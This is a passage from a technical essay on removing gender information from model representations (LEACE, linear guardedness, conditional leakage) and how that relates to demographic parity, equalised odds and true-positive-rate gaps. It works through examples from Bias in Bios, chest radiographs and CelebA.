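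Erasure can close gaps in true positive rates if the original classifier relied on gender stereotypes. Suppose there are 900 male and 100 female surgeons, and 900 female and 100 male nurses. A classifier that recognised 90% of the male surgeons and female nurses but only 50% of the female surgeons and male nurses would label 860 men and 140 women as surgeons, and gender could be guessed from its predictions 86% of the time. A classifier that recognised 80% of every group would label 740 men and 260 women as surgeons, and gender could be guessed 74% of the time. Moving from the first classifier to the second therefore lowers leakage and closes the gaps in both occupations. Lowering leakage further, to 50%, would open a new gap in at least one occupation, in favour of the gender that is rarer there, unless the predictions carried no information about occupation.

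De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the true positive rate gaps in Bias in Bios tended to favour the more common gender in each occupation. Erasure shifts these gaps in the opposite direction, so it can easily reduce them, but nothing in the procedure makes the shift stop at zero.

### Demographic parity against equalised odds

In this example, a classifier can satisfy both equalised odds and demographic parity only if it labels surgeons and nurses as surgeons at the same rate. Let *t* be the share of surgeons it labels as surgeons and *f* the share of nurses it labels as surgeons. Equalised odds requires *t* and *f* to be the same for men and women. The classifier then labels 0.1*t* + 0.9*f* of the women and 0.9*t* + 0.1*f* of the men as surgeons, a difference of 0.8(*t* − *f*). Demographic parity requires this difference to be zero, so *t* = *f*.

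Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, derive the general condition for two labels:

(*p*₀ − *p*₁)(TPR − FPR) = 0,

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the two groups' base rates, meaning the share of each group that truly has the label, and FPR is the false positive rate, called *f* above. Either the base rates are equal or the predictions are uninformative. The result itself is older, and *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) credits it to Barocas and colleagues.

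He and colleagues extend this result from final predictions to any score that a head might compute from *h*. Part (b) of their Proposition 1 assumes that the task label and the attribute are both binary and associated with each other, and that *h* is independent of the attribute. Under these assumptions, no score computed from *h* can be both informative about the task label and independent of the attribute among people with the same task label. Suppose a score has the same distribution for male and female surgeons, and likewise for male and female nurses. Men's scores are then a mixture of 90% surgeon scores and 10% nurse scores, and women's are the reverse. Because *h* is independent of the attribute, the two mixtures must be identical, so surgeons and nurses must have the same distribution of scores.

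*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) notes that demographic parity is compatible with a weaker requirement than equalised odds, namely equal TPRs for one of the two labels. Bargh and colleagues illustrate this with an invented bank that preselects mortgage applicants whom it expects to repay on time. A third of the experienced workers and a tenth of the young ones would repay on time. The bank can preselect 30% of each group and 70% of the reliable applicants in each, but it must then preselect 25.6% of the unreliable young applicants and only 10% of the unreliable experienced ones. A bank may accept that difference, but the weaker requirement helps less in occupation prediction, where the other label is also an occupation. If the only occupations are nurse and surgeon, every nurse wrongly labelled a surgeon is both a false positive for surgeons and a missed nurse, so unequal false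 positive rates for surgeons mean unequal TPRs for nurses.

With three or more occupations, a classifier can have equal TPRs and satisfy demographic parity even when men and women hold the occupations in different proportions. Suppose 40% of women are nurses, 30% surgeons and 30% teachers, while for men the shares of nurses and surgeons are swapped. A classifier can recognise 80% of the men and 80% of the women in every occupation and still predict 35% nurses, 35% surgeons and 30% teachers for both genders. It does this by labelling all the female nurses it misses as surgeons, and all the male surgeons it misses as nurses. The TPR gaps are zero and demographic parity holds, but equalised odds does not, because men and women in the same occupation get different wrong labels. The theorem for two labels therefore does not prove that perfect erasure must leave a TPR gap in Bias in Bios, which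 has 28 occupations, but it does remove any reason to expect that erasure will close one.

### The cost in accuracy

The 60% accuracy in the example is an instance of a general limit. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if a binary classifier satisfies demographic parity, the error rates of the two groups must add up to at least the difference between their base rates:

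Err(women) + Err(men) ≥ |*p*_women − *p*_men|.

The proof first bounds the classifier's error rate on each group, which must be at least the difference between the share of the group predicted to be surgeons and the share who are. Demographic parity makes the predicted share the same for both groups. The gap between the groups' real shares can't exceed the sum of their distances from this common predicted share, so the two error rates must add up to at least the gap between the real shares.

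The base rates for surgeons in the example are 10% and 90%, so the error rates for men and women must add up to at least 0.8, and one of them must be at least 0.4. The half-and-half classifier meets both limits exactly. It is 60% accurate for both men and women but has a 44-point TPR gap for each occupation, so equal overall accuracy does not imply equal TPRs within an occupation.

Zhao and Gordon point out that their bound weights the two groups equally regardless of size, so the overall error can be small even when the error for a minority group is large. For example, a classifier that labels 90% of each group as surgeons can be right about every man and wrong about 80% of the women. If women made up 1% of the population, its overall error would be 0.8%.

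The same argument works with any number of occupations if the difference in base rates is replaced by the share of men whose occupations would have to change to match the women's. Based on Akbari and colleagues' figures for Bias in Bios, this share is about 29% for the predictions of a classifier on unerased vectors. If the true occupations differ by a similar amount, the error rates for men and women must add up to at least 0.29 in any classifier that satisfies demographic parity. But ordinary classifiers on this task are about 80% accurate, so their two error rates already add up to roughly 0.4. The bound therefore rules out a near-perfect classifier that satisfies demographic parity, but it doesn't show that erasure must make existing classifiers less accurate.

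Equalised odds imposes no such limit, because a perfect classifier always satisfies it. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) reports this as an argument by Hardt and colleagues for preferring equalised odds to demographic parity, and adds an exception for predictions deliberately adjusted as affirmative action.

### Linear guardedness promises less than independence

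Most of the methods that researchers use on language models aim for linear guardedness, which requires only that men and women have the same average representation. *LEACE* includes a proof that this is equivalent to "statistical parity" for every linear predictor. Statistical parity is normally another name for demographic parity, but the proof defines it as equal average scores:

E[*f*(*h*) | Z = *z*] = E[*f*(*h*)] for every group *z*.

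A head that sorts people into occupations compares scores with a threshold or with each other, and two groups with the same average score can have different shares above a threshold. In the earlier one-number example of linear guardedness, both genders average zero, but a head that labels everyone with a positive value a surgeon will apply that label to 90% of the men and 10% of the women. Linear guardedness therefore guarantees neither demographic parity nor equal TPRs.

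Linear guardedness conflicts with equal treatment within occupations, much as independence does. Part (a) of He and colleagues' Proposition 1 covers this case. If *h* linearly guards gender and gender is associated with occupation, no linear score can have different averages for surgeons and nurses but the same average for men and women within each occupation. The overall averages of such a score for men and women would differ by 0.8 times the difference between surgeons and nurses, and linear guardedness forbids any overall difference. If a linear score is informative, this difference must be cancelled, either by a shift in one gender's scores or by a different separation between the occupations for men and women.

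In the simpler case, the eraser shifts all scores for one gender by the same amount. Suppose that before erasure nurses of both genders score 0 on average and surgeons score 1. If 90% of the men and 10% of the women are surgeons, men average 0.9 and women 0.1. An eraser could equalise these averages, and keep surgeons one point above nurses within each gender, by lowering every man's score by 0.8. Male surgeons would then average 0.2 and male nurses −0.8, while women's scores would not change. If scores are normally distributed around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.5, a head that labels everyone above the shared average of 0.1 as a surgeon correctly labels 96% of the female surgeons but only 58% of the male ones. It labels 47.5% of women and 52.5% of men as surgeons, so demographic parity also fails slightly.

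The shift also makes rankings less accurate. He et al. derive formulas for this effect, again assuming normal scores with equal spread. Before erasure, a randomly chosen surgeon ranks above a randomly chosen nurse 92% of the time. Afterwards, a male surgeon ranks above a female nurse only 61% of the time, while a female surgeon ranks above a male nurse more than 99% of the time. Male surgeons paired with female nurses make up 81% of all surgeon-nurse pairs, so the overall figure falls to 67%. Real erasers can also change the rankings within each gender, and a nonlinear head may recover some of the lost accuracy.

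### Recovering gender with a linear head

In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) asked whether a head's predictions could reveal gender when no linear probe can find it in *h*. They studied log-linear models, which include logistic regression and its multiclass extension, softmax regression. A representation is log-linearly guarded if no such model predicts gender with an appreciably lower log loss than a constant guess. Earlier researchers had assumed that a linear head could not recover gender from a guarded representation, because no linear probe can.

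For a linear head with two labels, limiting how well linear classifiers can predict gender also limits the difference in how often men and women receive each label. One version of this result uses accuracy instead of log loss. If the groups are equal in size and no linear classifier predicts gender with more than ½ + ε accuracy, the shares of men and women who receive each label differ by at most 2ε. This is because the head can itself be used as a linear gender classifier. The bound holds however unevenly men and women are spread across the true occupations, so it limits the demographic parity gap but not TPR gaps.

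With more labels, the guarantee fails. For example, suppose four clusters of people lie in a plane, one in each quadrant, with women in the upper right and lower left and men in the upper left and lower right. If the clusters are equal in size and symmetrically placed, both genders have their average at the centre, and logistic regression can do no better than a constant guess at predicting gender. But a linear head with four labels can give each quadrant its own label by using weight vectors that point into the four quadrants. Anyone who knows which label goes with which quadrant can then infer gender from the predictions without error. Each label's score is still linear and has the same average for men and women, but choosing the highest of the four scores is nonlinear and divides the plane into regions that no single line could separate.

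Ravfogel and colleagues then tested this on BERT representations of Bias in Bios, using an eraser that searches for a projection on which linear gender classifiers fail. When they trained ordinary heads to distinguish two occupations, for 15 random pairs, the predictions revealed little about gender. They also trained heads whose labels served only to convey gender. With two labels, these heads recovered some gender information from new biographies, because the erasure did not fully generalise to them. With four to eight labels, the heads recovered almost all the gender information.

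The adversarial experiment shows how much gender information a linear head's labels could reveal if the head were built for that purpose. It doesn't measure how much an ordinary head with 28 occupations would reveal, since such a head isn't trained to reveal gender. Its labels may still reveal some if the regions that best separate the occupations also separate men from women.

### When the labels are biased

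The objection to demographic parity depends on the true labels being worth matching. Bargh and colleagues distinguish labels that record what happened, such as "repaid the mortgage on time", from labels that record a past human decision, such as whom a company hired. If the hiring was discriminatory, equalised odds measures how evenly the classifier reproduces those discriminatory decisions. Demographic parity needs no labels, which is one reason Bargh and colleagues find it in official use. For example, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends an equivalent measure for assessing risk profiling.

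Suppose the task in the nurses and surgeons example is to find people with the ability to be surgeons, and that 500 of the women and 500 of the men have it. Hospitals appointed only 100 of the able women and rejected the other 400, while they appointed all 500 able men and 400 other men. A classifier that selects exactly the 1,000 able people is perfect when measured against ability, but when measured against the hospitals' decisions it is 60% accurate and has a 44-point TPR gap in favour of women. These figures are the same as for the half-and-half classifier above, and the two cases differ only in what the labels mean.

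This defence also assumes that men and women are equally likely to have the ability, and that the classifier can find the right people. Demographic parity does not ensure the second, and the classifier can't learn which nurses the hospitals wrongly rejected from labels that record only the hospitals' choices. The defence also depends on what the recruiter wants. The labels in Bias in Bios come from the occupations stated in the biographies. They may reflect unfair access to medical training, but a recruiter looking for practising surgeons has no reason to treat them as wrong.

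Fair representation learning trains an encoder to produce representations that are independent of the protected attribute, which is also the goal of perfect erasure. Researchers developed it to enforce demographic parity, but others have since applied it to tasks such as medical diagnosis, where the aim is the best possible performance for every group. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro et al., 2024) proves that it can't help in such tasks if the training and test data have the same distribution.

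Their proof makes the idealised assumption that, with unlimited data, ordinary training encodes all the information that helps predict the label and nothing else. If ordinary training encodes the attribute, the attribute must therefore help predict the label, and removing it loses information that would also have helped on the test data. If ordinary training doesn't encode the attribute, there is nothing to remove. Unlike Zhao and Gordon's theorem, the proof doesn't give the size of the loss, but it also covers cases where the base rates are equal and the groups differ in some other way, such as how a disease appears on a scan.

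Jones and colleagues tested this on five medical-image datasets with eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. When the training and test data came from the same source, an adversarial method for learning fair representations was at best about as accurate as ordinary training for both groups in every combination. They then biased one group's training data and tested on unbiased data, which is the situation in which parity is defended. The method helped the affected group when the bias came from altering its images and the attribute was easy to detect in those images. It gave little benefit when they had dropped some of the group's examples to change its base rate, or had corrupted its labels. The defence should be strongest for corrupted labels, although these experiments measured diagnostic accuracy and did not include human decisions like hiring.

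Outside such experiments, the defence is hard to test. If the test labels contain the same bias as the training labels, a classifier that reproduces the bias will score well. A proper test requires unbiased data, and Jones and colleagues point out that anyone who had such data could train on it directly and would not need fair representations.

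## Leakage within an occupation and the limit it sets on the gap

A TPR gap compares men and women in the same occupation, so the relevant leakage is conditional leakage, which is how well *h* predicts gender within a single occupation, such as among surgeons. Conditional leakage sets an upper limit on the TPR gap of every head that takes *h* as input.

### A gap is the score of a probe

Suppose a head correctly labels 80% of the male surgeons and 60% of the female ones. Someone who has only the head's labels for these surgeons could guess "man" wherever the label is "surgeon" and "woman" everywhere else. The guess is right for 80% of the men and 40% of the women, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two shares, is 0.60. In general, when men have the higher rate, the balanced accuracy is

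½[TPR(man, *y*) + 1 − TPR(woman, *y*)] = ½(1 + |Gap(*y*)|).

When women have the higher rate, swapping the two guesses gives the same result.

Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, proved this identity for a whole population, with the demographic-parity difference in place of the gap. Someone who sees only a yes-or-no prediction has four ways to guess the attribute: always guess one group, always guess the other, follow the prediction, or invert it. The two constant guesses score 0.5, so the better of the other two is the best possible. Among surgeons, the gap therefore measures exactly how well gender can be guessed from whether the head predicted "surgeon".

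The identity holds for balanced accuracy, not ordinary accuracy. De-Arteaga and colleagues' classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female ones, so guessing "man" when it predicts surgeon and "woman" otherwise has a balanced accuracy of 0.58. But 85.4% of those surgeons were men, so this guess is right only 67% of the time, while always guessing "man" is right 85.4% of the time. Judged by ordinary accuracy, the classifier's predictions would appear to carry no information about gender, despite the 16.5-point gap.

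### From the probe to a ceiling

The head's answer is a function of *h*, so the guess is a probe on *h*. Let *B_y* be the balanced accuracy of the best possible gender probe among people in occupation *y*, with every function of *h* allowed. The guess can't beat the best probe, so ½(1 + |Gap(*y*)|) ≤ *B_y*, and therefore

|Gap(*y*)| ≤ 2*B_y* − 1.

This is the earlier limit on demographic parity, applied within one occupation.

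Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, proved a version of the bound for tasks with two labels. They gave the adversary the true label as well as *h*, and showed that the adversary's best score limits the sum of the groups' differences in false positive and false negative rates. *FARE* states the bound for demographic parity and notes that it extends to equalised odds among people with the same label.

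The bound limits the gap but does not predict its size. Suppose one coordinate of *h* records gender without error and another records occupation without error. The best gender probe among surgeons is then perfect, so the bound is 1, the largest gap possible, yet a head that uses only the occupation coordinate has no gap. A head reaches the bound only if it separates the surgeons exactly as the best gender probe does, and a head trained to identify surgeons is not trained to do that. If an eraser lowers *B_y* from 0.95 to 0.80, the bound falls from 0.90 to 0.60, but a head with a gap of 0.15 may still have that gap.

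A head's accuracy limits its gap too. If half the surgeons are women and a head recognises 90% of all surgeons, the gap can't exceed 0.20, because even if the head recognises every man, it must still recognise 80% of the women. The limit is much looser when women are a small minority. If they are 14.6% of surgeons, the same overall rate allows a gap of up to 0.68.

### Why a weak probe does not establish the ceiling

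A trained probe gives only a lower estimate of *B_y*, so a balanced accuracy of 0.52 among surgeons does not show that gaps are at most 0.04. However, the identity can be used to check the trained probe. If a head has a gap of 0.165, its predictions give a probe that scores 0.58, so a trained probe that scores 0.52 on the same surgeons has missed some of the leakage.

Even the best linear probe would limit the gap for only some heads. If a head compares one linear score with a threshold, the guess based on it is also a linear rule, so the best linear rule limits its gap. With 28 occupations, a linear head predicts "surgeon" where the surgeon score exceeds the 27 others. That region can have up to 27 flat sides, so a linear probe, which has a single flat boundary, may not be able to match it.

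*FARE* avoids the problem by restricting the encoder. A decision tree sorts people into a finite number of cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same representation. The best probe can then only pick a group for each cell, so counting the members of each group in each cell gives an upper confidence limit on its score. Applying this method only to surgeons certifies a maximum TPR gap for that occupation. However, the representation is coarse, and small occupations have few people to count. A theorem by Gupta and colleagues can also supply the limit, because its bound on demographic parity by mutual information holds in any population, including one made up only of surgeons.

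### What the label reveals and what the representation adds

He and colleagues studied conditional leakage as a privacy problem. A hospital shares representations of its images so that others can predict a diagnosis, and wants to limit what they can infer about another attribute of the patients. Part of that inference is possible from the diagnosis alone, because the diagnosis is associated with the attribute. They call this part imputation and separate it from what the representation *h* adds among patients with the same diagnosis.

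Suppose a label and an attribute each have two values, and let β be the share of one group that has the label minus the share of the other group that has it. The label alone then predicts the attribute with an AUROC of ½ + |β|/2, the imputation ceiling. In the example where 90% of the men and 10% of the women are surgeons and everyone else is a nurse, β is 0.8 and the ceiling is 0.9.

If *h* adds no information about gender beyond the occupation label, no probe can exceed the imputation ceiling. But a probe can also score below the ceiling when *h* still separates men from women within each occupation. An ordinary AUROC compares every man with every woman, and in the example only 18% of those pairs share an occupation, so the score mostly reflects how well *h* distinguishes surgeons from nurses.

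He and colleagues therefore use a conditional AUROC, which counts only pairs with the same label, and give the probe the true label as an extra input. Even with a strong probe, a value of 0.5 does not prove that nothing leaks, because the average may hide a label within which the probe does well.

### How erasure can create leakage within an occupation

The law of total covariance shows where the association between *h* and gender comes from. Let *q* be the share of people who are surgeons (Y = 1), ρ₁ and ρ₀ the shares of men among surgeons and nurses, and μ₁ and μ₀ the two occupations' average representations. Then

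Cov(*h*, Z) = (1 − *q*) Cov(*h*, Z | Y = 0) + *q* Cov(*h*, Z | Y = 1) + *q*(1 − *q*)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

The first two terms are the association within each occupation. The last term comes from differences between the occupations in both their average representation and their share of men. LEACE makes the left side zero. If gender and occupation are associated and the average representations still differ, the last term is not zero, so at least one of the first two must be non-zero to cancel it.

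In the earlier example of the eraser that lowers every man's score by 0.8, *h* is that single score. Before erasure, gender makes no difference to the scores within an occupation, so the covariance there is zero and the last term is 0.2. After erasure, the last term is 0.072 and the first two add up to −0.072. With the same normally distributed scores as in the earlier calculation, erasure raises the balanced accuracy of the best gender probe among surgeons from 0.50 to 0.79, which raises the ceiling on the surgeons' gap from zero to 0.58. The head with its threshold at the shared average has no gap before erasure and a gap of 0.38 after it, about two-thirds of the ceiling.

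The last term is zero when gender and occupation are independent, but LEACE can still leave leakage within occupations. For an attribute with two values, it removes at most one direction, and the direction that separates male from female surgeons may differ from the one that separates male from female nurses. SPLINCE, an eraser designed by Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, can also leave leakage within occupations. It preserves the covariance between *h* and the task label, and therefore the last term, so it must leave some association between *h* and the attribute within labels whenever label and attribute are associated.

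### Treatment history in chest radiographs

He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest radiographs from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was whether the image showed a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a pneumothorax. This makes β about 0.77 and the imputation ceiling 0.886. The representations came from RAD-DINO, an image encoder trained on chest radiographs. The researchers fitted the erasers on some patients, trained the probes on others, and tested on a third group. For each probe result, they used logistic regression or a neural network, whichever did better on validation data.

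| AUROC on new patients | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear head | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural-network head | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, a linear probe fitted and scored on the data used for the erasure had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as linear guardedness ensures. On new patients, the unconditional AUROC was 0.804, below the imputation ceiling, which also suggested that the representation added nothing to the label. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the AUROC was 0.771.

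That figure also gives a lower bound on the largest possible gap in outcomes. If no threshold on a score separates two groups by more than *J*, the score's AUROC is at most 1 − (1 − *J*)²/2. An AUROC of 0.771 therefore requires a *J* of at least 0.32. For at least one of the two diagnoses, a head built on the erased vectors could give positive answers at rates that differ by about 32 percentage points between patients with and without a tube.

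In a later exploratory analysis, the researchers checked whether the remaining leakage arose because the eraser had been fitted on other patients. They fitted it on the images to be released, and logistic regression still reached 0.564 among patients without a pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with one. These values are small, but estimation error does not explain them, because LEACE's guarantee held on these images.

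They also tested a method that regresses the representations on the attribute and subtracts the fitted part, much as the eraser above subtracts 0.8 from every man. Among patients with the same diagnosis, it raised a neural network's AUROC for predicting the tube from 0.877 to 0.944. It also increased leakage with two other encoders.

The study reports no TPR gaps, but one of its comparisons gives an average gap. The researchers measured how often the linear head ranked an image with a pneumothorax above one with neither pneumothorax nor tube, separately for treated and untreated patients. Each frequency equals a TPR averaged over thresholds drawn from the scores of the clear images, so the difference between the two is an average TPR gap. On the original vectors, it was 6.3 points in favour of treated patients, probably because the head relied on the tube to detect pneumothorax. After LEACE,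 it was 19.4 points in favour of untreated patients. The gap at the single threshold a hospital would choose could be larger or smaller, but in this case global erasure reversed the average gap and roughly tripled its size.

### Erasing within each label

Task-conditional LEACE, which He and colleagues introduced, equalises the groups' average representations within each label instead of overall. It estimates the direction that separates the groups among patients with a pneumothorax and the corresponding direction among patients without one, then removes both with a single linear map. Every example's label and attribute are needed to fit the map, but not to apply it. The last term of the covariance identity remains, so the attribute can still be predicted to the extent that the label predicts it.

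On the radiographs, LEACE lowered the linear head's AUROC by 0.176, and the task-conditional version lowered it by 0.042. The average gap between treated and untreated patients was 3.3 points in favour of the treated. Conditional leakage was almost the same with both erasers, so the benefit of the task-conditional version was that it preserved more accuracy, rather than better concealment. An ordinary probe scored 0.804 after LEACE and 0.857 after the task-conditional version, so anyone comparing the two with that probe would prefer LEACE.

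Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues (2023) had proposed a simpler form of the idea in *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*. They look for a low-dimensional projection in which the groups have equal means, and they suggest fitting it only on examples with the positive label when the aim is equal true positive rates. They also prove that if both groups' vectors are normally distributed with the same covariance, equalising the means makes the groups indistinguishable. If that condition held among surgeons, equalising the means would bring the ceiling on the gap to zero.

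The radiographs did not meet this condition. A neural network still predicted the tube with a conditional AUROC of 0.655, even with the task-conditional eraser fitted on the released images. The method also does not guarantee equal TPRs for linear heads, because it equalises only their average scores.

Small groups also weaken these results. Each test set contained only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax, and the eraser had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from about 100 such images. The probes' validation data contained between one and nine such images, too few to choose a probe by its conditional score, so the researchers used the unconditional score. They had also explored this dataset before fixing their hypotheses. Occupation prediction would be harder still, because the eraser would have to estimate a separate direction for each of 28 occupations from that occupation's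 biographies alone.

### Eighty-five pairs of face attributes

To vary the strength of the association, He and colleagues used CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They chose 100 pairs of attributes in advance, using one attribute as the task and the other as a stand-in for a sensitive attribute. Of these pairs, 85 had enough images in every combination. The values of |β| ranged from 0 to 0.684, and smiling and high cheekbones had the highest.

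With four encoders, the conditional AUROC after LEACE averaged between 0.860 and 0.900, and at least 91.5% of the original conditional leakage remained. A neural network without the label scored between 0.863 and 0.903, so the linear check missed this leakage mainly because it was linear rather than because it ignored the label. The difference between unconditional and conditional scores grew with the association between task and attribute but averaged only 0.003. When task and attribute are nearly independent, a strong unconditional probe scores almost the same as a conditional one.

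The researchers predicted that task-conditional LEACE would reduce the linear head's errors in ranking people from different groups, but this hypothesis failed. Although the loss over all pairs fell from 0.011–0.014 to 0.004–0.007, the drop was no longer significant after correction for twelve tests. In the third of pairs with the strongest association, the method removed about two-thirds of the loss. In the weakest third it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it can remove two directions where LEACE removes one. The case for erasing within labels therefore applies to strong associations, such as those between gender and nursing or surgery.

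### Training against an adversary that receives the occupation

In *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022) measured TPR gaps on Bias in Bios. They trained a small network on BERT's vectors together with an adversary trained to predict the subject's group. In their version, the adversary also received the true occupation and had a component for each one. The four groups combined gender with whether the person lived in a wealthy country. For each occupation, they summed the absolute differences between each group's TPR and the overall TPR, so their figures are larger than gaps between men and women alone.

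Without an adversary, the root-mean-square gap was 0.445. Among models chosen to lose at most about 5% of accuracy, an ordinary adversary reduced the gap to 0.380, and an adversary that also used the occupation reduced it to 0.363 at nearly the same accuracy. The standard deviations over five training runs were 0.022 and 0.026, so the difference between the two adversaries is smaller than the variation between runs. The gap also depended on how the adversary used the occupation. Adding the label to its inputs gave a gap of 0.401, worse than the ordinary adversary, while training a separate adversary for each occupation gave 0.345, with a standard deviation of 0.046.

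Han and colleagues did not train fresh probes within each occupation, so two explanations remain possible. The adversary may have left most of the conditional leakage in place, as adversaries did in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments. Or it may have removed much of it, lowering the limit on the gap, but had little effect on the differences that the occupation classifier relied on.

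## Erasure with the deployed classifier left unchanged

The limit set by conditional leakage applies to every head that could be built on *h*, but a company that keeps its existing head needs to know only about that one. Because the head's weights are fixed, an eraser's effect on each prediction can be calculated directly, and for LEACE the calculation is short.

### What LEACE takes from one score

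The eraser in *LEACE* is

r(*h*) = *h* − W⁺PW(*h* − E[*h*]).

The eraser first subtracts the average representation from *h*. The matrix W then whitens the result, rescaling the vectors so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated. P keeps only the part that covaries with Z, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. Finally, the eraser subtracts the resulting vector from the original *h*.

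If Z has two values, only one direction covaries with it. Let *c* be the vector of covariances between each coordinate of *h* and Z, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of *h*, which we assume has an inverse. Then W⁺PW equals *cc*ᵀΣ⁻¹/(*c*ᵀΣ⁻¹*c*), and the formula becomes

r(*h*) = *h* − *c* · *g*(*h*)/Var(*g*), where *g*(*h*) = *c*ᵀΣ⁻¹(*h* − E[*h*]).

Here *g* is the least-squares linear prediction of Z from *h*, minus its average. The variance of *g* is *c*ᵀΣ⁻¹*c*, the denominator above.

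Putting the erased vector into a linear head changes each score, or logit, *s* = *w* · *h* + *b*, by −(*w* · *c*) *g*(*h*)/Var(*g*), and *w* · *c* is just the covariance between the score and Z. So

*s*_new = *s* − [Cov(*s*, Z)/Var(*g*)] *g*(*h*).

The covariance between *g* and Z equals Var(*g*), so the new score has no covariance with Z, as linear guardedness requires.

A score that was uncorrelated with gender before erasure does not change, even if a probe could predict gender perfectly from *h*. For the other scores, LEACE estimates gender once per biography and subtracts a different multiple of that estimate from each occupation's score. The estimate comes from the text, so a woman whose biography resembles a typical man's gets the correction meant for men. The formula does not depend on anyone's true occupation.

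### A gap that reverses

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men (Z = 1) and women (Z = 0), all of them surgeons (Y = 1) or nurses (Y = 0). Of the men, 80% are surgeons, and of the women, 20%. The representation has two coordinates. The first is 2Y plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the second is Z itself. The head adds them and subtracts 1.5:

*s* = 2Y + Z − 1.5 + noise.

The classifier head labels everyone with a positive score a surgeon. Male surgeons score 1.5 on average and female surgeons 0.5, so it correctly labels 93% of the men and 69% of the women.

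Gender is one of the coordinates, so the best linear prediction of it is exact: *g* = Z − 0.5, with variance 0.25. The covariance between the score and Z is 0.55. Of this, 0.25 comes from the head's direct use of gender. The other 0.30 comes from the fact that surgeons score higher and more men are surgeons. LEACE therefore subtracts (0.55/0.25)(Z − 0.5), or 2.2(Z − 0.5), which leaves

*s*_new = 2Y − 1.2Z − 0.4 + noise.

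Male surgeons now average 0.4 and female surgeons 1.6. The head classifies 66% of the men and 95% of the women as surgeons. The gap was 24 points in favour of men and is now 29 points in favour of women. Logistic regression trained to predict gender from the erased vectors can do no better than a constant guess.

The correction of 2.2 has two parts. The first, 1.0, cancels the advantage the head gave men for being men. The other 1.2 lowers every man's score relative to every woman's because men are more often surgeons. If men and women were equally likely to be surgeons, the second part would be zero and LEACE would equalise the two rates at 84%.

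The company could get the same result by applying only 45% of the correction (1.0/2.2):

| Edit | Gender accuracy, logistic-regression probe | TPR, male surgeons | TPR, female surgeons | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93% | 69% | 88% |
| 45% of LEACE's correction | 100% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Full LEACE | 50% | 66% | 95% | 71% |

At 45%, the second coordinate still separates men from women without error, although its two values are closer together. The edit that closes the gap therefore leaves the probe's accuracy at its maximum. Choosing between the two edits by probe accuracy would favor the one that defeats the probe, even though it makes the gap larger than it was originally.

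LEACE did much better on Bias in Bios, where Belrose and colleagues report that it reduced the root-mean-square TPR gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while occupation accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. (They describe the classifier as fitted on the projected vectors, but they report results for refitting it separately, so these figures must be for the original classifier.) The correlation between each occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392. It stayed positive, so the remaining gaps still tended to favour the more common gender in each occupation, and LEACE had not overcorrected overall.

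A likely reason is that, with 28 occupations, no single one accounts for 80% of one gender and 20% of the other. The part of the correction that reflects who holds which job is therefore probably much smaller than the part that reflects the head's own bias. A company with a two-way classifier and a strongly segregated workforce probably wouldn't get the same result.

### Leakage that the head cannot read

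The prediction of a linear head that chooses among 28 occupations depends only on the differences between its scores, and 27 of these determine the rest. BERT's 768-dimensional vectors can therefore change along at least 741 independent directions without affecting any prediction. A gender probe reads all 768 dimensions, so if gender remains only in the directions the head ignores, a linear or nonlinear probe will detect leakage that can't influence this head.

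To put an upper limit on the gap a fixed head could have, a researcher should run the probe on the head's 28 scores, separately within each occupation. A researcher with labelled biographies does not need the probe, because the head already exists and its errors can be counted directly, for example by comparing how many male and female surgeons it classifies correctly.

Erasing harmless leakage can do damage. Suppose the head in the example had ignored the gender coordinate and used *s* = 2Y − 1 + noise. It would have recognised 84% of the surgeons of each gender. But its score would still be correlated with gender, because more men are surgeons, so LEACE would subtract 1.2(Z − 0.5). The rates would become 66% for men and 95% for women, the same as before. LEACE would have used the gender coordinate, which the head ignored, to change the coordinate that the head used.

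Shan and Mueller (2025) present evidence from a full language model that an attribute can stay readable while biased behaviour declines. They removed internal features of Gemma-2-9B that contributed to its associations between demographic groups and professions or education levels. Removing the features with the largest estimated effect on the biased outputs reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions, and the model could still recognise demographic groups from names. For bias about education, selecting features by correlation worked better. They measured stereotyping rather than a TPR gap, but the result is evidence against the idea that a model must lose an attribute before it can stop using it in biased ways.

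### Equal probe scores, different predictions

LEACE is one of many projections that linearly guard Z. For a binary attribute, any map of the form

r(*h*) = *h* − *c* · [*v* · (*h* − E[*h*])], with *v* · *c* = 1,

gives men and women equal average vectors. Passed through a fixed head, it changes each score by −Cov(*s*, Z) times *v* · (*h* − E[*h*]). All these maps remove the same direction, *c*, but they use different vectors *v* to decide how far to move each biography along it.

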